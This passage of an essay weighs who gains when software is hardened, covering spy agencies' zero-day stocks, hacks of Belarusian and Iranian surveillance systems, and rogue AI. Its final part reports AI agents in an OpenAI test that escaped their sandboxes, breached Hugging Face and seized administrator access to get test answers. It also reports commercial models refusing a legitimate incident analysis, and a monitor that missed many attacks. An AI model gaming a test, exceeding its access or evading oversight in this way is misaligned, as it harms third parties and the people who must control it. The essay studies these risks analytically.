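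The same year, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws that researchers had reported, mainly in browsers and phones, and made a higher estimate: a second party finds 15% to 20% of flaws within a year. If an agency kept 100 flaws for a year, someone else would find about six of them by RAND's estimate and 15 to 20 by the higher one. Part of the gap probably comes from the samples, since professionals had picked Busby's flaws for being hard to find. Both estimates are probably too low, because neither study could count flaws that a hostile agency found and kept secret.

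Thieves can also steal exploits. In 2016 a group called the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools for breaking into Cisco and Fortinet network equipment. EFF (2016), citing a Reuters investigation, reports that an employee or contractor had left the tools on a remote computer about three years earlier, and that the NSA learned of the mistake soon afterwards. The agency watched for signs that anyone else was using them, apparently saw none, and didn't warn the equipment manufacturers.

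In 2017 the Shadow Brokers published an NSA exploit for Windows called EternalBlue, and in May the WannaCry ransomware used it to spread around the world. Britain's National Audit Office found that WannaCry disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts. NotPetya, which used EternalBlue among other methods, followed in June, and the White House put its damage at more than $10 billion. Microsoft had released a fix in March, so victims who hadn't installed it share some of the blame, but they would have had years to install it if the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it.

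Hive's unpaid ransoms and EncroChat's seized money come to around $1.1 billion, a fraction of NotPetya's damage. The comparison is crude because it leaves out the murders that police prevented by reading EncroChat messages and whatever the NSA learned through EternalBlue, which is secret. It also mixes two practices. EternalBlue was a zero-day that a spy agency had held for years, while the police who hacked LockBit, if the PHP story is right, used a flaw that had been public for six months. The evidence against stockpiling is therefore much stronger than the evidence against police hacking, which favours Bellovin and colleagues' plan over Aitel and Tait's.

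### Agencies' stocks after the patching of 2026

No agency publishes the size of its stock, so the effect of AI-driven patching has to come from indirect evidence. In a steady state, the number of flaws an agency holds is

N = a × L

where a is the number it acquires per year and L is how many years each one lasts on average. Healey's "fewer than ten a year", combined with RAND's seven years, gives at most 63, which fits his estimate of dozens.

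AI is reducing L for widely used software. In ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power*, two former US officials, one of whom advises Anthropic, discuss how Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in open-source code that experts had thought secure. In August 2026 PHP's maintainers received private reports of flaws that let anyone run commands on a server without a password, which AI models had helped find. They released the fix in October, and the NSA told organisations that couldn't install it at once to take their sites offline, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The flaws no longer worked on servers that were patched or taken offline, either for any agency that had been keeping them secret or for any police force hoping to enter the next LockBit the same way.

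In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) argues that a zero-day in software heavily examined with AI models is already halfway to being public, and that buyers should expect it to stop working at an unpredictable time. Her firm does offensive security research, so she has an interest in how customers price zero-days, but her reasoning doesn't depend on that. The Cipher Brief predicted that agencies would lose hidden access as companies patched their software, then rush to replace it with AI-made exploits.

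The replacement seems to be under way. The NSA is reportedly using Mythos for its own hacking (Semafor, *US National Security Agency reportedly using Mythos for hacking*). The Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching* predicts that AI will make zero-days cheaper and quicker to find for spyware companies, whose customers include governments. If L fell from seven years to one, an agency would need seven times as many new flaws per year to hold the same stock. These numbers are illustrative, but a sevenfold increase looks possible. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* describes models that can write in hours an exploit that used to take an expert weeks or months.

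So far there is no sign of a general shortage of zero-days. Google saw attackers exploit an average of 11 a month in 2026, up from 8 in 2025, Help Net Security reports. These figures cover criminals and spyware companies as well as governments. The rise could mean that agencies are using up flaws before they expire, a possibility that *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days* raises but also gives reasons to doubt. For example, an agency that expects AI to find plenty of new flaws has little need to hurry. Stocks probably turn over much faster than they did, but whether they have shrunk is unknown.

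When flaws are found and fixed faster, the case for keeping any particular one secret is weaker. It will yield intelligence for a shorter time, and someone hostile is more likely to find it in the meantime. Faster turnover also strains a process in which officials weigh flaws one by one. Healey and Daniel want the US process changed because of the coming surge in discovered flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House has set up for sharing flaws that AI finds. Sharing them should lead to more of them being fixed.

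Police who rely on old flaws have lost less. *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws* (Miller, 2026) reports that AI models are finding flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Machines whose owners are slow to update therefore have more known holes. According to *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* (Hindustan Times), Google has found a criminal system that compares software before and after a fix, works out what changed and attacks sites still running the old version, with no human involved. Police with a warrant could use similar tools against a gang as careless as LockBit.

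But the same AI can install a gang's updates within the hour. If a gang did this and also signed its commands, as Conficker's creators did, police would have to rely mostly on informers, stolen passwords and physical access to the machines. EncroChat's servers were in France, where police could reach them with a court order, but a gang can rent servers in a country whose police won't help.

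## Surveillance states: who gains when their systems cannot be hacked

Weak security may matter more to a regime's opponents than to detectives, because detectives who can't hack a gang can sometimes get a court order for its servers, while nobody can get one against a secret police force in its own country. Outsiders have repeatedly broken into surveillance states' systems since 2021, though many of them were not dissidents.

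### What the Cyber Partisans took in Belarus

Alexander Lukashenko has ruled Belarus since 1994. He claimed victory in the August 2020 election, which the US and other governments called fraudulent. Mass protests followed, and police arrested thousands of people. That September, a group of anonymous Belarusians, mostly technology workers, began hacking the government under the name Cyber Partisans. Their early hacks were symbolic, such as adding Lukashenko to the police's online "most wanted" list. In the summer of 2021 they copied police and interior ministry databases.

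In *The hackers trying to overthrow Belarusian leader Lukashenko*, Gallagher describes lists of alleged informants, personal details of intelligence officers, footage from police drones and detention centres, and phone calls from the ministry's wiretap system. In one call from two days after the election, a man the hackers identified as a Minsk police colonel tells a subordinate to seize and beat people sitting on park benches. The ministry had also been tapping its own senior officers.

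Reporters have confirmed some of the hackers' claims. DW's *Belarus hackers vow to overthrow regime* (2021) describes a test in which reporters gave the hackers a Belarusian colleague's name and within minutes received the colleague's passport photo, address and parents' details, including a typo that was also in the passport. DW also saw screenshots of a ministry database called Street Riots, which listed almost 39,000 people. Lukashenko more or less confirmed the breach when he told ministers who couldn't protect their computers to write things by hand and put them in drawers. *How Belarus's 'Cyber Partisans' Exposed Secrets Of Lukashenko's Crackdowns*, a Washington Post article carried by Charter 97, says reporters could not verify who was speaking on the tapes, but no official had publicly disputed them.

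The size of the wiretap archive is only the group's claim, and its figures are hard to reconcile. It told the Post that it had 5.3 million recordings. Its spokesman told Gallagher that the audio ran to between one and two million minutes, which would make the average call 11 to 23 seconds long. A few weeks later the group told DW that it had hundreds of thousands of hours, at least six times as much, though it may still have been downloading or counting. The group is also the only source for the sabotage of more than 240 surveillance cameras.

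ByPol, an organisation of former Belarusian police officers, used the leaks to investigate abuses, and the data featured in a US congressional hearing before new sanctions in August 2021, according to the Kennan Institute, a research centre in Washington. The sanctions might well have come anyway, since Belarus had forced down a passenger plane that year to arrest a journalist. The hackers had apparently hoped that senior officials would lose their jobs, but none did. Surveillance also kept growing, and in March 2025 the interior ministry counted 60,000 cameras with face and number-plate recognition, according to the EU's asylum agency, the EUAA.

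### The railway attacks

In January 2022, as Russian troops were arriving in Belarus for the invasion of Ukraine, the Cyber Partisans encrypted computers belonging to the Belarusian state railway. They offered the key if the troops left and 50 political prisoners were released. Neither happened, and the following month Russian forces advanced on Kyiv from Belarus. Schrijver and Ducheine, writing in a Dutch military journal, judged that the attack had little effect beyond electronic ticketing, internal documents and the machines that the group said it had encrypted.

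Dissident railway workers describe larger effects. Fortune (2022) quoted Sergei Voitehowich, a former employee who helps run their online forum, as saying that hackers had damaged a traffic-control system and disrupted trains near a junction between Minsk and Orsha. He later told Bloomberg Businessweek, in *Belarus's New Revolutionaries* (2022), that hacking and physical sabotage together had held up Russian military equipment for a week in March. The magazine could not verify this. Even if the delay happened, it is unclear how much of it the hackers caused, because people from ByPol were also setting fires along the lines.

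Hardening might have stopped some of these attacks. The railway ran outdated PCs, and the Cyber Partisans knew that its staff used pirated software. Schrijver and Ducheine think an employee may have downloaded malware along with a tool for unlocking such software. Ordinary maintenance would probably have been enough to prevent that. The spokesman told Gallagher that an associate had first got into a government building and broken into the interior ministry's network from inside. Officials there also reused passwords, and verified code alone would not have fixed either problem.

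Better security seems to slow the group down. In November 2026 it claimed to have wiped servers at Rosstat, Russia's statistics agency, after six months in the network. It called Rosstat's security more robust than that of the airline Aeroflot, which it had attacked in 2025 (Antoniuk, 2026, *Russia's statistics agency confirms cyberattack claimed by Belarusian and Ukrainian hackers*). Rosstat confirmed an attack but said it had found no evidence that its databases had been compromised.

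The people in these files had no say in who took their data. The Cyber Partisans copied the country's entire passport database, and admitted to DW that handing over the colleague's details so readily was a mistake. They also published the names and addresses of people who had denounced their neighbours to the police. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Belarusian hacktivists admit to 2023 breach of Russian state healthcare network* that they broke into the Moscow health department's network in 2023, and that a Russian security company concluded the intruders had accessed sensitive medical information.

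ByPol built its own face-recognition system from 10 million stolen passport and driving-licence photos, and uses it to identify suspected spies and police officers who beat protesters. Aliaksandr Azarau, a ByPol member and former police lieutenant colonel, told Businessweek that there is no problem if the face belongs to just a student. ByPol may act that way, but no court supervises it, and Belarusians who never joined either side now have two organisations searching their photos.

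### Tehran's traffic cameras

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest. Cameras on the subway use face recognition to find women who aren't wearing the mandatory headscarf. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike killed the country's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Financial Times reported that Israel had hacked Tehran's traffic cameras and watched through them for years. One camera showed where Khamenei's bodyguards parked, according to *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026). Israeli intelligence used the footage to build files on the guards' addresses, their working hours and the officials they protected.

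The Financial Times cited two people familiar with the operation. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) also cites two anonymous sources, an intelligence official and someone briefed on the strike, who may be the same two people. The CIA also had a human source, and the New York Times attributed the timing of the strike to CIA intelligence about where Khamenei would be that morning. So the cameras probably helped, but an outsider can't tell whether the strike would have failed without them.

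Iranian exile groups had used similar weaknesses for different purposes. In 2021 one leaked footage of abuses in Tehran's Evin prison, and in 2022 another claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around the city. Israel was choosing targets for a war, and it did not need the consent of the Iranians whose movements it had been recording. A dissident might see all three break-ins as blows against the regime, but some of the Iranians being recorded hated Khamenei and still had to live under the bombing. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* points out that some modern cameras also transmit a numerical description of each face, so an intruder could use a system that identifies dissidents to find the same people.

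Democracies have badly secured cameras too. Kang and Mednick cite Israeli media reports that Hamas hacked cameras in southern Israel to watch army patrols before its attack of 7 October 2023.

Iran had plenty of warning, since a senior member of its parliament said publicly in September 2025 that Israel controlled the cameras at Tehran's intersections. Sanctions made repairs harder, because Iran relies on older systems and pirated copies of Windows. About four hours into the war, the government resorted to a cruder defence and shut down the internet across the country, though Uren (2026), in *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran*, notes that it also does this to suppress protest.

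A state that can't secure its computers can disconnect them, as with Iran's blackout and Lukashenko's drawers full of paper, but its officers then lose much of what made the computers useful, such as searching millions of records in seconds. Weak security therefore hinders surveillance even when nobody breaks in, and hardening would remove that hindrance. The hindrance is easy to miss because it produces no leak for journalists to report.

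### Hardening face recognition

People can also resist a surveillance system without breaking into it, by confusing the software that interprets the pictures. They can do this with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a machine-learning model makes a mistake. For instance, a specially designed pattern on a pair of glasses can stop a face recogniser from matching the wearer to their passport photo.

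A typical recogniser converts each photo x into a list of numbers f(x). It then compares two photos by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and lower when they differ. It declares a match if

cos(f(x), f(y)) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the operator sets. Suppose τ is 0.4 and a protester's face normally scores 0.7 against the passport photo. Patterned glasses bring the score down to 0.3, so the protester goes unrecognised. The police then retrain the recogniser on altered faces until the same glasses bring the score down only to 0.6, and it matches the protester again. (These numbers are invented.) By retraining it, the police have hardened the recogniser.

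Albert and colleagues imagine this contest over several rounds. Protesters wear masks, so the state adopts software that can recognise partly covered faces. The protesters switch to adversarial clothing, and the state defends its software with a free toolkit from the Chinese company Baidu. They print special glasses, and the state gives up on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues concede that the scenario may seem far-fetched, but they worry that each defence could push the state towards more intrusive surveillance, while the engineers who built the defences thought they were only making software more reliable.

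They would also lose the use of other attacks. A photographer at a protest can alter pictures before posting them so that software is less likely to detect the faces. Someone who was refused a loan may be able to find out whether a model used their race only by extracting information that the lender wanted to keep private.

*Adversarial for Good?* (2021) examined whether researchers consider these questions. It used papers from the 2020 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, which required authors to discuss the social effects of their work in an impact statement. A search of 1,918 titles for words such as "robust" and "attack" found 154 papers. A manual check left 91 relevant papers, of which 88 had an impact statement. Four researchers classified the statements. All four read the 16 papers that the conference had singled out for distinction, two read each of the others,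 and they settled disagreements by discussion.

Of the 88 statements, 62 (70%) were judged to treat robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Eleven did not, and 15 could not be classified. Thirty-eight statements presented attackers as the bad side and defenders as the good side, eight rejected that view, and 42 took no position.

This is decent evidence that the authors rarely mentioned police states. It is weaker evidence about what they believed, because 58 of the statements mostly repeated the paper's conclusions, as required statements often do. The classifiers also favoured protective uses of attacks. One of the papers they quote fairly counters that no technique for improving robustness works only in beneficial applications. The authors who named applications mostly had self-driving cars and health care in mind, and a car that misreads a stop sign can kill people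 in any country.

How much dissidents would lose depends on how well the attacks work now. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, tested Fawkes, a program with more than 500,000 downloads. It alters photos before people post them, to mislead any recogniser later trained on them. But a company that has copied the photos can wait for better software, and the person who posted them can't alter those copies. Fawkes came out in July 2020, and a recogniser published the following March already defeated it through ordinary progress in the technology, without being hardened against Fawkes in particular.

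Clothing and glasses designed to defeat recognition software are more promising, because the state has to choose its software first and the wearer can then adapt. But a protester usually can't test a design on the software the police use, and may not learn that it failed until officers arrive.

Published success rates for altered photos are also too high. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, found that recent studies typically gave recognisers the whole photo or a rough crop, whereas real systems find the face, straighten it and crop it closely. Under realistic conditions, one standard method's success rate fell from 54.8% to 24.3%. A stronger method's rate fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%, but it lost between 20% and 69% of its protection against three newer recognisers. Designing the alterations to account for the cropping recovered much of the loss.

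So far, hardening recognisers has probably harmed dissidents less than Albert and colleagues feared, since many of the tools for evading recognition didn't work well to begin with. It could harm them more if the tools improve. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism*, Barez, Friend and colleagues want researchers to build such tools, including face scrambling that runs on a phone and patterns that people can wear, and accept that this risks an arms race. Hardening also has a benefit unrelated to the regime's interests. The same methods can make a recogniser match one person to somebody else's face, and in a police state a robust recogniser would help protect that other person from being wrongly identified.

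### Phones and the spyware trade

The Cyber Partisans also depend on hardened systems. If the Belarusian KGB could read their computers, it would learn their names and probably their sources. Agents have posed as IT experts to get into the group, which now takes up to six months to vet new members, according to The Record's *How the Belarusian Cyber Partisans are fighting a digital war*. The group's spokeswoman has no access to the stolen data, so kidnappers couldn't force her to hand it over.

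Most dissidents have only a phone, and governments get around end-to-end encryption by buying spyware that reads messages on the phone itself, as the police software did on EncroChat's phones. Installing spyware remotely takes an exploit, and on an up-to-date phone that often means a zero-day. In 2025 spyware companies topped Google's list of groups exploiting zero-days, ahead of states such as China, according to the Atlantic Council. The Israeli company NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-days at once and switched between them as phone makers released fixes.

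Every security fix that reaches dissidents' phones makes it harder for governments to spy on them. Apple's Lockdown Mode, which turns off features that attackers often abuse, makes exploits harder to build. Rewriting phone software in languages such as Rust, which rule out common memory errors, would remove whole classes of flaws that spyware exploits. Spyware vendors can look for other flaws, and AI is helping them, but they have to keep paying for the search.

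Democracies need this protection too. Uren reports that Predator, spyware made by Intellexa, targeted dozens of Greek politicians, and that a Greek court later sentenced the company's head and three other executives to at least eight years in prison.

Hardening does much less for someone in custody. The EUAA reports that police in Belarus demand access to phones during home searches, sometimes with violence. They also get identifying details from telecoms companies, and a 2024 decree requires taxis and minibuses to share passenger data with them. None of this requires an exploit. A state that can make phones accept its own certificate key can also read some encrypted traffic without hacking them. But Belarusian police can't search a home in Warsaw, so they have to rely more on hacking and infiltration to spy on exiles. Exiles therefore probably gain more from hardened phones than people who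 stayed in Belarus.

### The database and the phone

The two effects of hardening are easier to compare when set out by controller.

| System | Controller | Who may get in if it is weak | What hardening changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police files and wiretaps | The state | Dissidents, foreign agencies, blackmailers | Abuses stay secret, and so do the details of people in the files |
| Street cameras | The state | Exile groups, foreign armies | Leaders are harder to track, and so are ordinary people, except by the state |
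| A dissident's phone in Minsk | The dissident, until police seize it | Spyware users, criminals | Remote spying is harder, but forced unlocking still works |
| An exile's phone in Warsaw | The exile | Spyware users, criminals | The regime loses one of its few ways in |

A dissident loses almost nothing when their phone is hardened. Hardening the central database hurts the people in it by removing a chance to expose the regime, though it also gives them some protection from anyone else who might steal their records. If everything became equally secure tomorrow, the Belarusian police would still have telecoms records, informers and force. Their opponents would still have defectors such as Azarau, but could no longer get terabytes of files by hacking.

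That trade would probably favour exiles and make less difference to people inside the country, judging by the evidence from Belarus. The leaks there embarrassed the regime and helped document its crimes, but they didn't force out anyone senior. The harm spyware has done to dissidents is much harder to measure, since many victims never learn they were spied on. In Iran, perfect security would mainly have hurt the Israeli military, and whether that counts for or against hardening depends on one's view of the war.

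Systems won't all become secure at once. Phones are ahead for now because Apple and Google send fixes to hundreds of millions of people, while a ministry has to replace its old PCs itself. AI could close that gap by maintaining the ministry's machines cheaply. A government with money could also move its most sensitive files to partly verified systems, like those Russian companies already sell, and ban hardened phones for everyone else.

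### Could an AI-run regime last indefinitely?

A regime with perfect computer security would still depend on people. Azarau says he left the police after witnessing election fraud and hearing commanders give illegal orders. The Cyber Partisans say disaffected members of the security forces helped them too. An AI system doing Azarau's job might never object to anything.

Institutions drift away from their founders' aims partly because leaders die and successors want different things. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could remove these causes. A regime could store a detailed description of its goals, or an AI system that has those goals, in many places, then staff its offices with AI and check the AI's conduct against the stored originals. They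 conclude that such an institution could competently pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They claim this would be feasible but don't argue that it is likely.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a version without a dictator, in which the values built into AI systems that govern stay fixed while people's moral views change.

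The error-checking part is ordinary engineering. Suppose each copy of a record has a probability p of becoming corrupted in a given year, independently of the others. With three copies and a majority vote, the record is lost only if at least two go wrong, which has probability

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

If p is one in a thousand, three copies reduce the risk to about three in a million, and five copies to about one in a hundred million. Each year the regime replaces any bad copies and starts again.

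But the calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, which is roughly true of disk failures in different cities. Break-ins may not be independent. If the machines holding all five copies run the same software, an intruder with one exploit could alter every copy, and the vote would then confirm the forgery. Keeping some copies offline or on different software would help, but a regime that wanted its records to survive hostile outsiders as well as accidents would still need hardening. Protecting records from these outsiders is where secure computers would matter most to the argument for durability.

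A regime might not be able to do this, because it would need AI systems that reliably pursue the goals it gives them, and current methods for ensuring this are imperfect. Error correction would also preserve any mistakes in the original. This is limited comfort, though, since an institution with the wrong goals might be just as hard to remove, even for the ruler.

A regime with secure systems can still be attacked physically. Hacked cameras may have helped to find Khamenei, but explosives killed him, and error correction does not protect a building from a missile. Finnveden and colleagues' strongest case for durability accounts for this by assuming that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself, a condition that Belarus alone would not come close to meeting.

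The ruler would also have to give up the power to edit the stored goals. As long as anyone keeps that power, a successor, a rival or a thief with the right key can change the goals, and the regime is only as stable as the person who holds it. But without it, the ruler can't correct a mistake or respond to a surprise that the original instructions handle badly. A secure autocrat has little reason to accept this limit, although an ageing one who distrusts his heirs might.

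## Rogue AI on seized computers: what hardening prevents and what it protects

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It may have nothing but computers, while an autocrat also has an army and a territory. It can't run without computers, so keeping them matters more to it than to a gang or a ministry.

Hardening a computer helps keep a rogue AI out, because each flaw fixed is one fewer way in. Once the AI controls the machine, hardening protects it from the engineers, police or soldiers who are trying to break in and stop it. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into another company's systems and then gained administrator powers over some of OpenAI's own within a fortnight.

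### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, able to act on a computer by themselves, with reduced safeguards and inside isolated virtual computers called sandboxes. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents stuck on these tasks turned a shared server into a message board, used flaws in the server to reach the internet, and looked for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

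On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials publicly exposed. The agents combined these with flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about and ran their own commands on 41 of its servers. OpenAI found that they went from running code on a single server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in under 13 hours. Most of the agents already had the right answers to the test, but they wrongly believed that it also checked how they had got them.

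Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own AI-based alerts. When its security team asked commercial AI models to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, the models refused. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that the team had tried a model from a leading US company. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, ran it on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days. It then closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

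xlr8harder, in *Secure Everything*, concludes that restrictions on AI hacking bind only defenders, and that governments should fund an enormous audit to harden everything. The audit is a good idea, but the break-in is poor evidence that restrictions never bind attackers, since OpenAI had loosened them for the test. OpenAI thinks the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. Hugging Face didn't want the safety measures removed either. It advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before they need it.

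OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were responsible. On 19 July a security alert led it to investigate, and the same day agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. Staff retook the cluster without hacking anything. They stopped the test runs, deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages, and began rebuilding the cluster. By 23 July they had shut down the work involving that family of models and locked away the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later they found and shut down one more version.

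The agents had administered the cluster but didn't fully control it, because OpenAI could still wipe and rebuild the machines. Better hardening would have made it harder for the agents to leave their sandboxes, without hindering staff who never needed an exploit. The delay came in realising that something was wrong. A monitoring tool had flagged the agents on 27 June, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

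Most of these details come from OpenAI, though Hugging Face described the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) also spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' conduct for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. An AI that wanted to keep the machines would presumably try to lock OpenAI's staff out, but these agents wanted test answers, and OpenAI's timeline of 16 events includes no such attempt.

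### RAND's measures of last resort

RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a much worse case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and is about to cause a catastrophe. It considers three measures that the United States might be able to take quickly, alone and with global effect.

One is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground. The electromagnetic pulse from such an explosion induces a voltage in any wire below. At its strongest, the field reaches 50,000 volts per metre, so a single centimetre of exposed wire picks up

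50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts

which can destroy small components. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold and brings this down to 50 volts, and Vermeer thinks large data centres may be especially well shielded. Each explosion would produce a field above three-quarters of the maximum over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would therefore take 50 to 100 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. They could wreck the power grid that people need, and any used abroad would look to other nuclear powers exactly like a first strike. Secure software makes no difference to any of this, although thick walls do.

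Shutting down the internet would stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and coordinating its copies. The US could try to make the largest network companies withdraw their routes, or disable the servers at the root of the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run those servers, nine of them in the US. But an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. People could also disconnect cables at the exchange points where networks meet, but there are more than 1,500 of these, and traffic also travels over private links and satellites. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and key groups of undersea cables would disrupt most traffic, and that the remaining traffic would take other routes.

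None of this requires a flaw in the AI's own machines, and the signing keys behind newer routing protocols might serve as a partial off switch. The main obstacle is the redundancy that engineers built into the internet so it would survive failures. A shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to hunt it down without the internet.

The remaining measure is to use other AI tools against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the rogue's machines and use up its computing power, while a "hunter/killer" would find the rogue and delete it. Both would first have to break into the machines. Vermeer says in a footnote that the vermin could work only if the rogue had not "inoculated" its machines against them. A hunter/killer would face the same problem, but it would have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue might have to rely on whatever computing power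 it could find on other people's devices.

Vermeer considers AI tools more likely to work than the other two measures, though still highly speculative. So hardening would do the most damage to the most promising of the three. But none of them looks reliable. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier RAND exercise in which people playing the president's security advisers responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so widely.

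### Power cuts and physical seizure

Vermeer left out power cuts to data centres because they act locally, which matters less when people know where the AI is running. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) think authorities would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system is running on identifiable hardware. But they conclude that US officials couldn't lawfully cut the power quickly. Somebody would first have to find the machines, and in two recent events backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. If the company refused to help, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

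None of these obstacles is a software problem. A data centre running perfectly verified code still stops when its generators run out of fuel or when police enter and switch off the machines.

An AI on machines all over the world is harder to stop in this way. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containing a rogue AI, by taking away the data centres, networks and power it depends on, from neutralising it. If people restored the power while copies survived, they would be back where they started. He warns that all but the most drastic measures assume the authorities can reach the machines, and a capable AI may have spread to home computers and other consumer devices. Shutting down whole power grids would probably harm billions of people. (Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's study before publication, so their views are not fully independent.)

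Some of his recommendations are themselves hardening. He wants people to have physical controls for shutting down power systems quickly, designed so that no AI can bypass them. An automatic cut-off should also disconnect the system if someone tampers with it. These changes would make a rogue AI easier to stop because they protect the shutdown controls for the people who need to use them.

### Emergency shutdown by the developer

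Most of the 2026 work on emergency shutdown concerns developers that still control their machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that switching a system off works only if people recognise the danger in time, can reach the parts involved, and can stop them without causing something worse. These conditions often hold for an AI running on known machines, but they may not hold once its activity has spread across several organisations.

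After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause a flagged agent's activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It wants to make shutdown fully automatic for severe cases, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Monitoring remains a weak point, though. When Anthropic tested a monitor of its own ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tests and caught only eight in all ten.

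*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that nobody deploy an AI system in a way that could prevent its emergency shutdown, for example by making other services depend on it. If one is deployed that way anyway, the fallback is to cut off its infrastructure, network or credentials. According to Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch*, British government guidance from August similarly warns that stopping an agent's own process may not be enough, and that staff may also have to cut its links to the network and to the machines running the model.

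Democratic congressman Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would require large AI companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and a company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day. DW explains that the company would shut a system down by disabling its own processes, without a physical switch.

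The bill's definition of an incident excludes "structured testing". The Hugging Face break-in began in a structured test but then went beyond it, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the bill would cover the break-in. The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

Neither this bill nor a similar proposal in Britain has become law. In September the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate AI Emergency Button Act (ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). British MPs proposed letting a minister, as a last resort, order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency (A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*). The British government rejected Lord Clement-Jones's "kill switch" amendment to the same British bill, arguing that blocking models in Britain wouldn't stop people building or misusing them elsewhere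 (TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*).

All these switches rely on permissions the developer already has, so it can fix every flaw it knows of and still use the switches. The flaws actually threaten the switches, because an agent that can forge administrator credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, might also be able to disable a shutdown command.

### When hardening reduces lasting losses

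Let s be the chance that a rogue AI seizes a set of machines, and r the chance that people then retake or disable them. The chance of a lasting loss is

s(1 − r)

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose s is 0.20 and r is 0.5, so the chance of a lasting loss is 0.20 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.10. The owner then hardens the machines, which cuts s to 0.05 but also cuts r to 0.1, because it closes most of the ways to break back in. The chance of a lasting loss is now 0.05 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.045. After a seizure, people are only a fifth as likely to get the machines back, but a lasting loss is still less than half as likely as before.

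To find the break-even point, write s′ and r′ for the values after hardening. Hardening helps if s′(1 − r′) < s(1 − r), which means

s′ < s(1 − r) / (1 − r′)

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.20 × 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.11, so hardening helps if it brings the chance of seizure below about 11%.

Losing countermeasures matters less when the chance of recovery, r, was already low. If r was only 0.1 and hardening reduces it to zero, s has to fall only from 0.20 to below 0.18 to compensate. If r was 0.9 and falls to 0.1, s has to fall from 0.20 to below about 0.022, a ninefold reduction. People who share RAND's doubts about stopping an AI that has spread worldwide should therefore worry less about hardening.

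For an AI in a known building, r may be much higher, but much of it comes from measures that don't need a software flaw. Let p be the chance that these measures work, including power cuts, physical seizure and the owner's own permissions. Let q be the chance that breaking in works when they have failed. Then

1 − r = (1 − p)(1 − q)

If hardening changes only q, to q′, the factor (1 − p) cancels out of the break-even condition, leaving

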